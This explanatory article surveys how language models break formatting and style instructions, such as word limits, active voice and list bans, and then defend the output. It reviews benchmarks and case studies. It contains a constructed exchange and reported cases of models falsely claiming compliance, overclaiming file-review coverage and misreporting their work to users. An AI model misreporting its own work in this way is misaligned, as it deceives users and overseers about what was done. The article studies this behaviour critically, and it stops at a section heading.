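# When language models ignore formatting and style instructions and defend the result as better

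## What it means to ignore a style instruction and defend the result

Users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often attach style constraints to their requests, such as a length, a grammatical voice, or a ban on bullet points. Models sometimes break a constraint and then defend the result, either as following the constraint or as reading better for breaking it. Users report the two behaviors together, but researchers have mostly studied them separately, and often on tasks other than writing.

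Here is a constructed exchange, which no real model produced. A user asks for one paragraph on why cities plant trees along their streets and sets three rules: active voice, under 60 words, sentences of varied length. The model answers:

> Street trees are planted by many cities to cool the pavement in summer. Rainwater is absorbed by their roots before the drains below can be overwhelmed. Dust and exhaust particles are caught by the leaves along the busiest roads. Noise from passing traffic is softened by a dense row of mature trunks. Walking is encouraged by the shade that is offered to people on foot.

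Below its answer, the model adds a note: "This keeps within your 60-word limit. Each sentence opens with what the reader cares about, which is stronger than opening with the city or the tree. The sentences move from heat to rain to dust to noise to walking, so the variety is there."

The paragraph has 65 words, five over the limit. All five main verbs are passive ("are planted", "is absorbed" and so on), so every sentence breaks the active-voice rule. Each sentence has 13 words, so the lengths do not vary. The paragraph scores zero out of three, and would score the same without the model's note.

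A deviation is output that breaks a style constraint in the request, whatever the cause. If the model adds a note defending that output, a tester has to check separately whether the note is true. A model's ability to follow constraints and its ability to report them can even move in opposite directions. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that ordinary training on five recipe-writing constraints left a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, obeying the constraints but less able to list them on demand. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task.

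### Four responses to a breach

The note in the example defends the output in three ways. The first sentence falsely claims that the model followed the constraint, which a word count can disprove. The middle sentence claims that deviating from the instruction served the user better than following it would have. That may be true of the prose, but the user still doesn't have the text they requested. The last sentence claims that what the model did amounts to what the user asked for. Counting can't refute this claim, because it replaces the user's meaning of "varied" (length) with another one (topic).

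The fourth response, a plain admission, is missing from the example. It would read "This is 65 words, five over your limit" and would not defend the extra length.

A model can also ignore a style instruction and say nothing about it, and any count should record these cases separately. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where they asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files each had opened. When the review was incomplete, the model falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining fifth. The same three categories apply to style instructions, although reviewing files is a very different task.

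An apology does not reliably show that a model has changed its position. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had challenged a factual answer, an explanation or a piece of advice. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim.

### Three kinds of rule

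Checkable constraints are style constraints that a short program can test, such as a word limit, a banned character or a number of bullet points. Even these can be ambiguous. For example, whoever writes the program must decide whether to count "60-word" as one word or two.

Checking for active voice requires a grammatical parser, software that identifies the subject and whether it performs or receives the action. A simpler search for "was" followed by a word ending in "-ed" will catch "was planted", miss "was sung" and wrongly flag "was excited". Even a careful human reader can't settle some cases, because a sentence like "The shop was closed" may describe an event or a state.

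Variety in sentence length can be measured by counting words, but variety in structure requires parsing the sentences, and the usual measurement covers only length. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a rule to vary sentence length and structure and to mix simple, compound and complex sentences. Their program split the text into sentences and took the standard deviation of their word counts, which measures how widely the lengths spread around their average. The models passed between 87% and 99.7% of the time. But a paragraph alternating five-word and 25-word sentences, all built on the same pattern, would also score well, so the high pass rates are little evidence that the models varied structure.

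Other rules, such as a warm tone, a flowery style or no over-explaining, need judgement, and human readers disagree about whether a text follows them. In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers how well GPT-3's output matched a requested style. The workers' agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but this figure measures agreement between people. Purpura and colleagues used a second language model as the judge for rules of this kind. Its yes-or-no verdicts had agreement of 0.82 and 0.83 with those of two experts, whose agreement with each other was 0.94. Narrower questions and trained readers probably account for much of the difference from the crowd workers.

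The defences available to a model depend on the kind of rule it ignored. A reader can easily expose a false claim about word count, but may be unable to refute a claim that the response's tone is equivalent to the one requested. Some of these claims about tone will be fair.

### How tests score compliance

Most automatic testing of checkable constraints is based on IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. IFEval has 541 prompts containing 25 types of rule, such as "no commas" or "at least 400 words", and a program tests each reply. The per-rule score is the share of all rules that the model kept. The per-prompt score is the share of prompts in which it kept every rule, which is what matters to a user who needs all the rules followed at once. If a model gets two prompts with three rules each, and keeps all three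 in one and two in the other, its per-rule score is five out of six, or 83%, and its per-prompt score is 50%.

Each score also has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring tests the reply as it stands. Loose scoring tests eight versions of it, made by deleting any combination of the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and passes the rule if any version passes. This is meant to forgive an opening such as "Sure, here it is:". Zhou and colleagues warn that it can also pass replies that should fail, as it would with the street-tree reply. Deleting that reply's first line, which is the whole paragraph, leaves only the 44-word note, which is under the 60-word limit.

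IFEval tests only one of the three rules in that exchange, the word limit, and not voice or sentence variety. It also doesn't check whether the model's remarks about its own text are true. Its scoring is still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives both per-rule and per-prompt results. A high score may also reflect familiarity with the test. Pyatkin, Malik and Graf wrote 58 new checkable constraints for *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) and found that most models had overfitted to the small set in the older benchmarks and did not generalise well to the new ones.

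Arithmetic explains the gap between the two scores. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, and failures on different rules are independent, the chance of following all *n* rules is 0.9ⁿ. That is about 73% for three rules and 35% for ten. To follow all ten 90% of the time, the model would need to follow each one about 99% of the time.

Multiplying the success rates for each rule assumes that failures are independent. A model that follows each of three rules 90% of the time would follow all three in 70% of replies if no two failures fell in the same reply, and in 90% if the failures always occurred together. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found failures nearly independent across 36 types of constraint, though *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) identifies a minority of rule pairs that fail far more often than their separate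 rates predict. The original IFEval figures fit the simple formula well. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of rules in 2023, and the prompts averaged 1.54 rules each by Purpura and colleagues' count. Raising 0.836 to the power 1.54 gives about 76%, close to the measured per-prompt score of 77%.

### Where the behaviour might come from

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage, it may respond to a request for a paragraph in active voice with more requests, as if continuing a list of school exercises. Instruction tuning then trains the model to answer the request. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the model to make each word of the answer more probable, given the request and the words before it. The model therefore learns style rules largely from examples that follow them, and a broad range of examples seems to help.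 *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that carefully selected subsets of training data improved results on knowledge and answer quality, but the full collection did better on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

Preference training usually comes next. Human or automated judges compare outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each output a single score, then adjust the language model towards outputs with higher scores. That one score has to reflect everything the judge noticed. A judge who does not count words will not mark down a smooth 65-word paragraph, and a confident note beneath it might even raise the rating. This could plausibly teach a model both to ignore the instruction and to defend the result, though the mechanism alone does not prove that it does. Developers can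 also have a program give the reward when a reply passes a check, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that this significantly improved rule-following. This reward covers only what the program checks, so it will not make the note more honest unless someone writes a check for that too.

All this training gives the model a default style, which is how it writes without style instructions. When a model deviates from a requested style, it often falls back into this default. The scoring guide in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has one category for replies that ignore the requested style in favour of the default, and another for replies that adopt the requested style in places and then revert. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced 4.91% of broken developer constraints to defaults overriding an explicit preference, as when a model added extra checks to a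 script that the developer wanted kept minimal. That is probably an undercount, since they put nearly three quarters of the violations in a residual category for instructions the model had clearly received but not followed.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Alnasser and colleagues, summarising 2024 work by Sharma and others, describe it as a general property of models trained on human preferences, partly because judges favoured agreeable answers. Ignoring a user's rule looks like the opposite, but researchers disagree about whether falsely claiming to have followed it is sycophantic. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, treats agreeing to a procedure and then silently skipping it as a form of sycophancy, whereas Smyth and colleagues keep overclaiming separate because their users had expressed no opinion for the model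 to echo. On the broader definition, Shin has the better case for false claims of compliance, because "I kept to your limit" is what the user hopes to read. A claim that breaking the rule improved the result fits less easily, since it tells the user that the rule was a mistake. Experiments on sycophancy mostly test whether a model gives way when a user pushes back, not whether it makes either kind of claim.

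### What kind of evidence exists

Descriptions of models breaking a style instruction and then defending the result come mainly from users' own accounts. These accounts show that it happens and what the defences sound like, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens, because people seldom write about the times a model did as they asked.

Controlled experiments give rates for only one part of this behavior at a time. IFEval and its successors measure deviation from instructions, but not what the model says about it. Studies such as those by Smyth and colleagues and by Shin compare a model's statements with records of its actions in file reviews and prescribed procedures. Other studies examine the reasons a model gives. In one case from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a model following a planted instruction to leave out Lincoln explained the omission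 in the voice of an expert historian.

A search of research preprints, which did not cover forums or news sites, found no measurement of how often models ignore a style instruction in writing tasks and defend the result as better. The nearest figure comes from Tang and colleagues, who examined 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the model had done. The model had misreported its own work in 22.58% of those episodes, and in 27.56% of the misreports it had also broken an explicit constraint. Both problems therefore occurred in about 6% of the episodes. Because the study counted only episodes in which developers objected, this figure is not a rate per request, and it omits false reports that developers never noticed. It also covers false claims that a condition was met, so it excludes claims that breaking an instruction improved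 the result.

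## A 75-word limit: missing the number and misreporting it

A word limit is about the easiest style constraint to check, and models still miss it. In 2026 a team at the University of Illinois Chicago built a system that answered patients' questions from their hospital records in at most 75 words. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details, and Mohammad Arvan's *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries* describes the work for general readers.

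The task came from a research competition. Each case paired a patient's question with an excerpt from the clinical notes and a clinician's answer for comparison. The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It drafted candidate answers, used them to select the relevant sentences from the excerpt, then wrote a final answer from those sentences. The prompt for the drafts specified 70 to 75 words, third-person sentences about "the patient", the past tense for events in hospital and the present tense for the outlook.

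A program checked each answer's length, citations and format. If the answer failed, the system returned it to the model, named the error and asked for another attempt. On the cases the team had used to tune the system, 85.9% of outputs passed first time. On new cases only 64.3% did, and word count accounted for 94.9% of the errors. With more attempts, compliance on the new cases rose to 72.8%, 86.2%, 91.1%, 98.1% and eventually 100%. Arvan and colleagues write that five attempts were enough, but according to their table about nine of the 470 outputs still failed after the fifth.

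The pass rates don't quite support Arvan's conclusion that the model "couldn't count to 75". The prompt set a target just below the limit, and finished answers averaged 72.7 words on the tuning cases, so an answer only 4% longer than average was over the limit. The rates also count a 76-word answer and a 120-word answer as the same failure. If the prompt had asked for 60 words, answers would probably have passed far more often, with less information in each.

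The case shows only that the model missed the limit. The system made the model reply in a fixed data format, and neither account describes it claiming to have met the limit or arguing against it.

### Why the answers stayed hard to read

The retry loop corrected the length of the system's answers but not their style. The team compared the system's answers with the clinicians' on 45 measures across 20 cases. The two sets matched closely in word count and number of sentences, but the system's answers scored 13.9 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs, while the clinicians' scored 10.7.

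The scale's formula shows where the gap came from:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The system's sentences were 1.9 words longer on average, which adds about 0.7 of a grade. The remaining 2.5 grades must come from longer words, which averaged roughly a fifth of a syllable more. Consistent with this, the system's words averaged 6.12 characters, compared with 5.39 for the clinicians' words, and it used fewer function words such as "of" and "the".

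The word limit may have made this worse. A long word counts the same as a short one, and every function word counts too, so a model near the limit can save words by writing like a textbook. "Medication-induced hypotension" is two words, while "low blood pressure caused by the medicine" is seven.

Arvan attributes the problem to "constraint interference", in which the model satisfies whichever instruction the system reinforces most and neglects the others. Arvan also notes that every word-count failure triggered a retry, while nothing checked the reading level. That missing check is enough to explain why the loop corrected the length but not the reading level. After the competition deadline, the team split the job into three calls, which wrote an answer, rewrote it in a clinician's style and then cut it to 75 words. The reading grade fell to 12.5 and the word count stayed on target, but the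 process took 9.5 times as long. The result fits the interference theory but doesn't establish it, because a call devoted to style would probably help anyway.

It is also unclear how firmly the system asked for plain language. Arvan writes that the model was explicitly told to use it, but the technical paper's description of the prompt mentions tense, third-person sentences and word count, not plain language.

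*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports a similar split for GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. Its system retried passages of the wrong length. The models came within 12% of the requested length on average, but only 21% to 32% of passages matched the requested reading level. Passages at the two easiest levels were easier than requested and those at higher levels were much harder, so models don't always write more difficult prose than requested.

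### Why a number is hard to hit

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic says its Claude models average about 3.5 English characters per token. At that rate, counting one space per word, 75 words of the clinicians' prose would take about 137 tokens and 75 words of the system's prose about 153. The number of tokens at which the model should stop therefore depends on the words it has chosen.

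The model also has no built-in counter that keeps an exact running total, as a word processor does, but training can produce a rough substitute. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how many characters have appeared since the last line break, which helps it continue text with lines of a fixed width. When they altered this internal count, the model broke lines in different places, which shows that it uses the count. But simple classifiers trained to read the count from the model's internal state were typically off by about five characters on lines of up to 150, and the signals became less precise further along the line.

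A word limit also requires planning. At word 68 of 75, a model can finish neatly only if the current sentence can end in seven more words, and it can't trim what it has already sent. It has to settle the content and the shape of the sentences early, with only an estimate of how many words they will take. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that models do carry such an estimate, though a rough one. It trained simple predictors to read the remaining length of an output from a model's internal state. On maths problems and other questions in ordinary language, the predictors' errors were mostly 52% to 89% as large as those from always guessing the typical length.

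Poor estimation can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes continue past a sentence ending that would have met the limit. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) examined a model that had to write 30 to 40 words. In 233 of the 253 outputs that ran over, a sentence had ended within that range. Stopping there might have dropped a required word or broken a rule about the number of sentences, so the model may have exceeded the word limit to follow another rule. The overruns appeared before preference training, so that stage can't have introduced them.

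Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, paused three small models at the end of each sentence and inserted the true length so far. With these counts, Qwen3-8B's average miss fell from 61 words to 21 when it summarised government reports to a set length between 100 and 400 words. The share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, with almost no loss of quality. The lack of a running count therefore accounts for a large part of the problem in that model, but not all of it, since more than half the summaries still missed by over ten words.

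Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, a help page for developers, once warned that word limits work less well than limits on sentences or paragraphs, because models count tokens instead of words. Anthropic has since removed the warning.

### Miscounting a finished text

Models also make mistakes when counting the words in a finished text, a different task from writing to a limit because the whole text is available and nothing remains to plan. Xiao and colleagues showed each model its own summaries and asked how long they were. The estimates were fairly accurate for short texts and got worse as the texts grew. Among the Qwen models, better estimates were associated with better control of length.

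*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) built on that link by rewarding four small models for hitting a requested length and also training them to count the words in their own output. The models gained about 21 points on length tests, but the method beat the strongest reward-based alternative by only 4.6 points. Most of the gain therefore probably came from rewarding the right length, and a little from the counting practice.

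A model's errors in reporting its own length can also lean towards the length requested. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked models to add a word count to the end of each text. In the examples it highlights, models overran short limits but reported too few words, and fell short of long limits but reported too many. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested number even when it had written a different amount. That is a false claim of compliance, although the prompt required a figure and the model may have had no better one to give.

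A model can count correctly and still misjudge whether a text meets a limit. A user on a web forum gave Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, chat logs between a coach and a client and asked whether the coach had kept to a maximum of ten sentences. Claude listed messages of two to seven sentences and repeatedly concluded that the coach had broken the limit. The user also quotes Claude stating that the coach never came close to ten. Claude had usable counts but compared them wrongly with the limit, so it reported compliance as a breach. GLM-4-9B-Chat did the reverse. Claude was also judging someone else's writing, so the example is a poor guide to how it would have judged its own.

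### The same limit in different words

The phrasing of a limit affects whether a model follows it. For *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short factual or explanatory requests and attached the same requirement to each in several wordings. They ran each combination of request and wording three times on up to thirteen models and checked everything visible in the reply. The main results leave out the Gemini models, whose recorded replies were very short regardless of the number in the prompt.

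One rule required exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Another required a given keyword exactly once, and a third allowed anything from 8 to 12 words. For each rule, the team compared a positive instruction, a direct prohibition and an instruction to avoid any other result. The table gives the wording for the exact count. For the range rule, the model was told to stay within 8 to 12 words, not to fall outside that range, or to avoid falling outside it.

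| Form | Wording for the exact count | Exact count (11 models) | Keyword exactly once (6 models) | 8 to 12 words (6 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| Prohibition | "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 55.3% | 85.8% |
| Avoidance | "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 44.3% | 80.6% |

Every drop from the positive form is statistically clear except the prohibition's in the last column. Under the keyword rule, models usually failed by leaving the word out. With one Gemini model included, the share of replies without the keyword rose from 22.8% for the positive form to 58.9% for the avoidance form. Some models may have taken "avoid" to apply to the keyword itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected, with compliance at 88.0% and 91.0%, while GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3%.

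Negative wording alone doesn't explain the results. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the positive form, at 50.1%. In a follow-up with nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%, against 54.9% for the original. For a rule about data format, the avoidance wording scored highest. The clearest practical lesson for word counts is to state the number early and directly.

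Human readers had little trouble with the odd phrasings. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, but that wording cut the models' compliance by 12.2 points. Losing count over a long text can't explain the failures, because the required answers were at most twelve words long and the results changed when only the instruction did.

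### Where current models stand

In LIFEBench (2025), Zhang and colleagues combined 360 tasks with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and asked for a text equal to, at most or at least each length. The score for the "equal to" rule depends on the relative deviation *d*, which is the actual length minus the target, divided by the target. It is 100 × e^(5d) for a text that is too short and 100 × e^(−2d) for one that is too long. With a target of exactly 60 words, the 65-word paragraph about street trees would have scored 85 and a 55-word version would have scored 66. The formula penalizes shortfalls more heavily on the grounds that a reader can delete surplus words.

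Of 26 models, 23 scored below 60 on the "equal to" rule. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored highest, at 75.4. Upper limits were much easier because any short enough text complies, and 19 models scored above 90 on them. Results were worst at 4,096 words and above.

Those models are now out of date, and newer ones do fairly well with small limits, at least on average. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) gave eight models caps of 50 to 200 words and found that their average lengths tracked the caps closely, so some individual replies probably went over. With a cap of 1,000 words, average lengths ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of those averages are under the cap, so staying under a cap shows little about how precisely a model controls length.

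Long documents still seem to cause trouble. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked models for military planning briefs, told them about a 3,000-word cap, and enforced it before grading. The sixteen main models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrote at least 480 briefs. Only 285 stayed under the cap, so at least two in five reached or exceeded it. The extra length might have earned higher scores if the cap had not been enforced, because scores followed length much more closely when there was no cap.

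### What a miscount can explain

A miscount alone can produce a false claim of compliance. If a model estimates its 65-word response at 58 words, it can report meeting a 60-word limit without any tendency to flatter the user. The cause is less clear when the reported figure repeats the requested one, as with GLM-4-9B-Chat. The repetition may reflect a tendency to flatter, or the model may be using the only number available.

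A wrong count can't explain why a model defends 90 words as clearer than the 60 requested, because the model is already treating the text as too long. It also can't explain why a model claims its text is equivalent to what was requested by changing what "60 words" means, for example by leaving the opening sentence out of the total.

Researchers could separate these causes by giving a model the true word count before it comments on its text. If miscounting caused a false claim of compliance, that claim should disappear. The model could still claim that the extra words help the reader, and might do so more often, because it would now have an overrun to explain.

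## Active voice and sentence variety: edits that follow the model's taste

A model may miss a word limit because it miscounts, but changing a passive sentence to an active one requires no counting. When a user asks for active voice or varied sentences, the model may follow its own default style instead. It can then defend the result with plenty of true advice from writing handbooks.

### Which passives survive an edit

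*NC Bench* is a public benchmark from Novelcrafter, which makes software for fiction writers. In one test, the model must put a 606-word detective story about a stolen painting into the active voice. A program checks for 26 expected conversions. Twelve of the original passives specify who performs the action, as in "forced open by the intruder". The reader has to infer it in the other fourteen.

NC Bench (2026) ran the test on LFM-2 24B, a small model from Liquid. The prompt told the model to convert every passive, infer any agent the story didn't name, and leave dialogue alone. The program accepted 14 of the 26 conversions, including ten of the twelve with a named agent and four of the fourteen without. It was slightly too strict, since it rejected "someone had used a crowbar to break in", which is active. Comparing the two texts by eye shows that ten passives remain, nine of them without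 a named agent.

NC Bench also gave the story to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Flash, with a longer list of rules. The model made all 26 passives active in its final version. It put long working notes before that version, although the prompt had asked for only the passage.

| Original | LFM-2 24B | Qwen3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "The front door had been forced open by the intruder." | "The intruder had forced open the front door." | "The intruder had forced the front door open." |
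| "The lock had been pried loose and tossed aside." | Unchanged | "The intruder had pried the lock loose and tossed it aside." |
| "The brick had been wiped clean of fingerprints." | "Someone had wiped the brick clean of fingerprints." | "The thief had wiped the brick clean of fingerprints." |
| "Twenty-three guests had been invited to Monday's viewing." | "Twenty-three guests had attended Monday's viewing." | "Mr. Crane had invited twenty-three guests to Monday's viewing." |
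| "The case would not be solved quickly" | "She knew the case would not be solved quickly." | "The police would not solve the case quickly" |

LFM-2 also made edits it should not have made. It converted a passive inside a line of dialogue, and it changed guests who had received invitations to guests who came, which matters in a story about suspects. The benchmark's check for invented content still traced all 58 edited sentences to the original. The run scored 86.3% overall because the total is an unweighted average of five checks, and four of them give full marks to unchanged text, so a model that returned the original story would have scored 80%.

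Qwen3.5 Flash added facts that aren't in the story. Its rules let a passive stay if the context gave no agent, but it still wrote that "the police" would not solve the case. It also called the thief "he", though the story never gives the thief's sex.

Difficulty explains these results better than taste does. When a passive sentence names its agent, the model only has to rearrange the words, and LFM-2 usually managed that. Otherwise, the model has to choose an agent and fit it into the sentence as the new subject. LFM-2's prompt also asked it to keep sentence structure intact, which is hard to do while changing the voice. These are single runs of two small models under different prompts, so they don't establish a general failure rate. Both prompts asked for the text alone, so neither model was given room to defend its edits.

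### Repetition that the writer wanted

A model's own preferences are easier to see when the user leaves the style open. In May 2026 a blogger asked ChatGPT to rewrite two old posts, and *On my test of ChatGPT's rewriting* (The Little White Attic, 2026) prints passages from before and after. ChatGPT called many of the sentences in the first post "overly long and repetitive" and claimed that its version made the prose sharper while keeping the blogger's tone and arguments. The blogger replied that the repetition was the point.

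The blogger doesn't report asking ChatGPT to keep the repetition, so the rewrite broke no stated style constraint. The note still includes claims of improvement and equivalence, which also appear as defences, and both can be checked. ChatGPT listed concision among the main improvements, but the two paragraphs the blogger prints from that post went from 174 words to 175. The rewrite added a verdict that the film "feels conceptually muddled", which is harsher than the blogger's "odd thing". It also changed a clause about the director altering Anne Elliot's character from active to passive.

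The second post was about Jane Austen, and its paragraph uses "different" six times, including in "She adopts different tones. She uses different techniques." ChatGPT merged those two sentences and cut "different" to two uses. The result repeats fewer words, but its sentences vary less in length because the short, repetitive ones had provided much of the contrast. Both versions have nine sentences, but the standard deviation of their lengths, which Purpura and colleagues used to measure variety, fell from 8.3 words to 5.4.

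A commenter on the post blamed the handbooks' advice about variety and argued that an editor should leave a sentence alone unless it has a problem. The commenter also thought ChatGPT had made one very long sentence slightly clearer by splitting it.

### A style guide that the model agreed with

In *Co-Writing a Novel With an Agent*, Jason Craft describes working with an AI agent on a novel of a million words or more. Craft spent days on a style guide with explicit rules, which the model helped to improve. The model would agree with every point and then break the guide in the next scene, often by making characters talk like therapists ("You're safe."). A model can agree to a rule in one short reply, but agreeing doesn't ensure that it follows the rule over the next thousand words.

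Craft also called for fewer descriptions that say what something isn't, such as "Not quite a smile". The model would produce twenty of these per thousand words without intervention. Sometimes it kept one through revision and defended that one as "really cool and dramatically necessary".

That example shows the complete pattern, in which a model receives a specific rule, deviates from it and claims that the deviation improves the text. But it is one writer's paraphrase, perhaps exaggerated for comic effect, with no transcript or count of how often it happened.

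Craft suggests that the model follows positive instructions, such as "This character speaks in short sentences", better than prohibitions because it can't easily write and check for forbidden patterns at the same time. Its solution was to draft with only positive instructions and apply the prohibitions in a separate revision pass. A program then searched for known forbidden patterns. Craft reports an immediate improvement.

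The explanation may be right, but the new process changed several things at once, and an extra revision pass would probably help whatever the cause. The word-count tests by Zhan and colleagues also suggest that negative wording isn't the only cause. The revision pass was also flawed because the model tended to satisfy corrections by deleting text instead of rewriting it.

### Student essays and the "minimal" edit

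In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model's edits stray from what a writer would have done. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a draft, received comments from an expert and then revised the essay, so the team could compare every machine revision with a human one. They gave the drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five prompts to request a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a grammar edit, an expansion, and the completion of an essay from its first paragraph.

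The team measured changes in meaning with embeddings, long lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They reduced each list to two numbers, plotted each essay as a point, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a region with no human essays.

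The models also changed vocabulary more than the students did. On a scale where zero means that two drafts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3, while the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 under the minimal prompt with the expert's comments included. The models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. Embeddings depend on wording as well as meaning, so part of the common shift may reflect this move towards formal prose.

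The finding about minimal edits is weaker than it sounds. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the minimal prompt as a request for necessary corrections only, but the wording in their appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." This limits only the length, so the models were following the prompt when they rewrote the essays. Claude replaced more vocabulary under this prompt than under the general one, which used the word "revise" (0.57 against 0.48).

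The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is a better test of whether models limit their edits, and they changed the essays much less under it. Without expert comments, the average shift on the map was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. Under the minimal prompt, the shifts were 0.347 and 0.240.

Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the grammar shifts, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. These shifts were measured with a different embedding program, which has its own scale. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model had to go beyond grammar to act on them. In one case, the student's revision and GPT-5 mini's grammar edit both added reasons why people might oppose the cars, which suggests that the expert had asked for them.

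Other changes can't be excused this way. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. In its grammar edit, Claude wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason so that it no longer supports the conclusion. Another student called the cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help" and kept that sentence when revising. GPT-5 mini's minimal edit replaced it with a remark about "serious trade-offs".

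In a separate trial, the team asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Those who relied on it heavily found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people writing alone did, but were about as satisfied with the result. If the judges in preference training react the same way, a polished default style will earn good ratings even when it erases the writer's own.

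### Instructions that oppose the training examples

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a test around the idea that training conventions compete with instructions. They argue that people who write training examples follow an ideal format, with bullet points for advice and comments in code. A model trained on those examples may keep to the format when a user asks for something else, which they call "cognitive inertia".

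The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight categories. One category requires unusual formatting, such as ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Others require deliberate typos, code without comments or wrong answers to easy questions. Language models judged the replies, and after the team tuned the judging, the verdicts matched expert-checked scores 98% of the time. The table gives English scores out of 100 for six of the 22 models.

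| Model | All categories | Unusual formatting | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.7 | 68.4 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 73.7 | 72.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2 | 47.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 57.9 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 21.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 30.4 | 16.0 | 76.4 |

The formatting column is the most relevant to style constraints. It covers only 41 English questions, so each is worth about 2.4 points, but the spread from 16 to 73 is far too wide to be noise. The overall score is less useful here because it also rewards something close to disobedience. One category gives the model a multiple-choice question in which every option is wrong, and rewards it for saying so instead of choosing.

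Cognitive inertia explains some of this. These models are able to write a single paragraph, so failing to do so is clearer evidence of habit than missing a word count. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on the ordinary IFEval and fifteenth on this test. When the team sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher, so they could produce compliant answers. But leaving comments out of code also goes against a training convention, and every model scored above 60 on that in English and above 50 in Chinese, so conflict with a convention can't be enough by itself to defeat an instruction. The study also didn't vary the training examples, which would test the theory directly.

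Two of the published failures show how a defence could arise. Claude 4 Opus, asked to plan a trip without a list or segments, avoided the list but broke the text into paragraphs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was told to describe 23 high-protein foods and "strictly avoid using bullet point format", but it wrote a numbered list. A model could argue that numbers aren't bullets, and that would be literally true, but a user who bans bullet points almost certainly wants to avoid a list.

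These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones have become very good at following numerical instructions about length. By November 2026, NC Bench's *Tests* showed a top score of 100% for writing sentences of exactly 5, 10 or 20 words, and for summaries of up to 50 sentences. Each score comes from the best model on that task, and a required length doesn't conflict with a model's habits the way a ban on lists does. The scores therefore don't show how reliably a typical model sets aside its default style.

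### Where the usual defences are right

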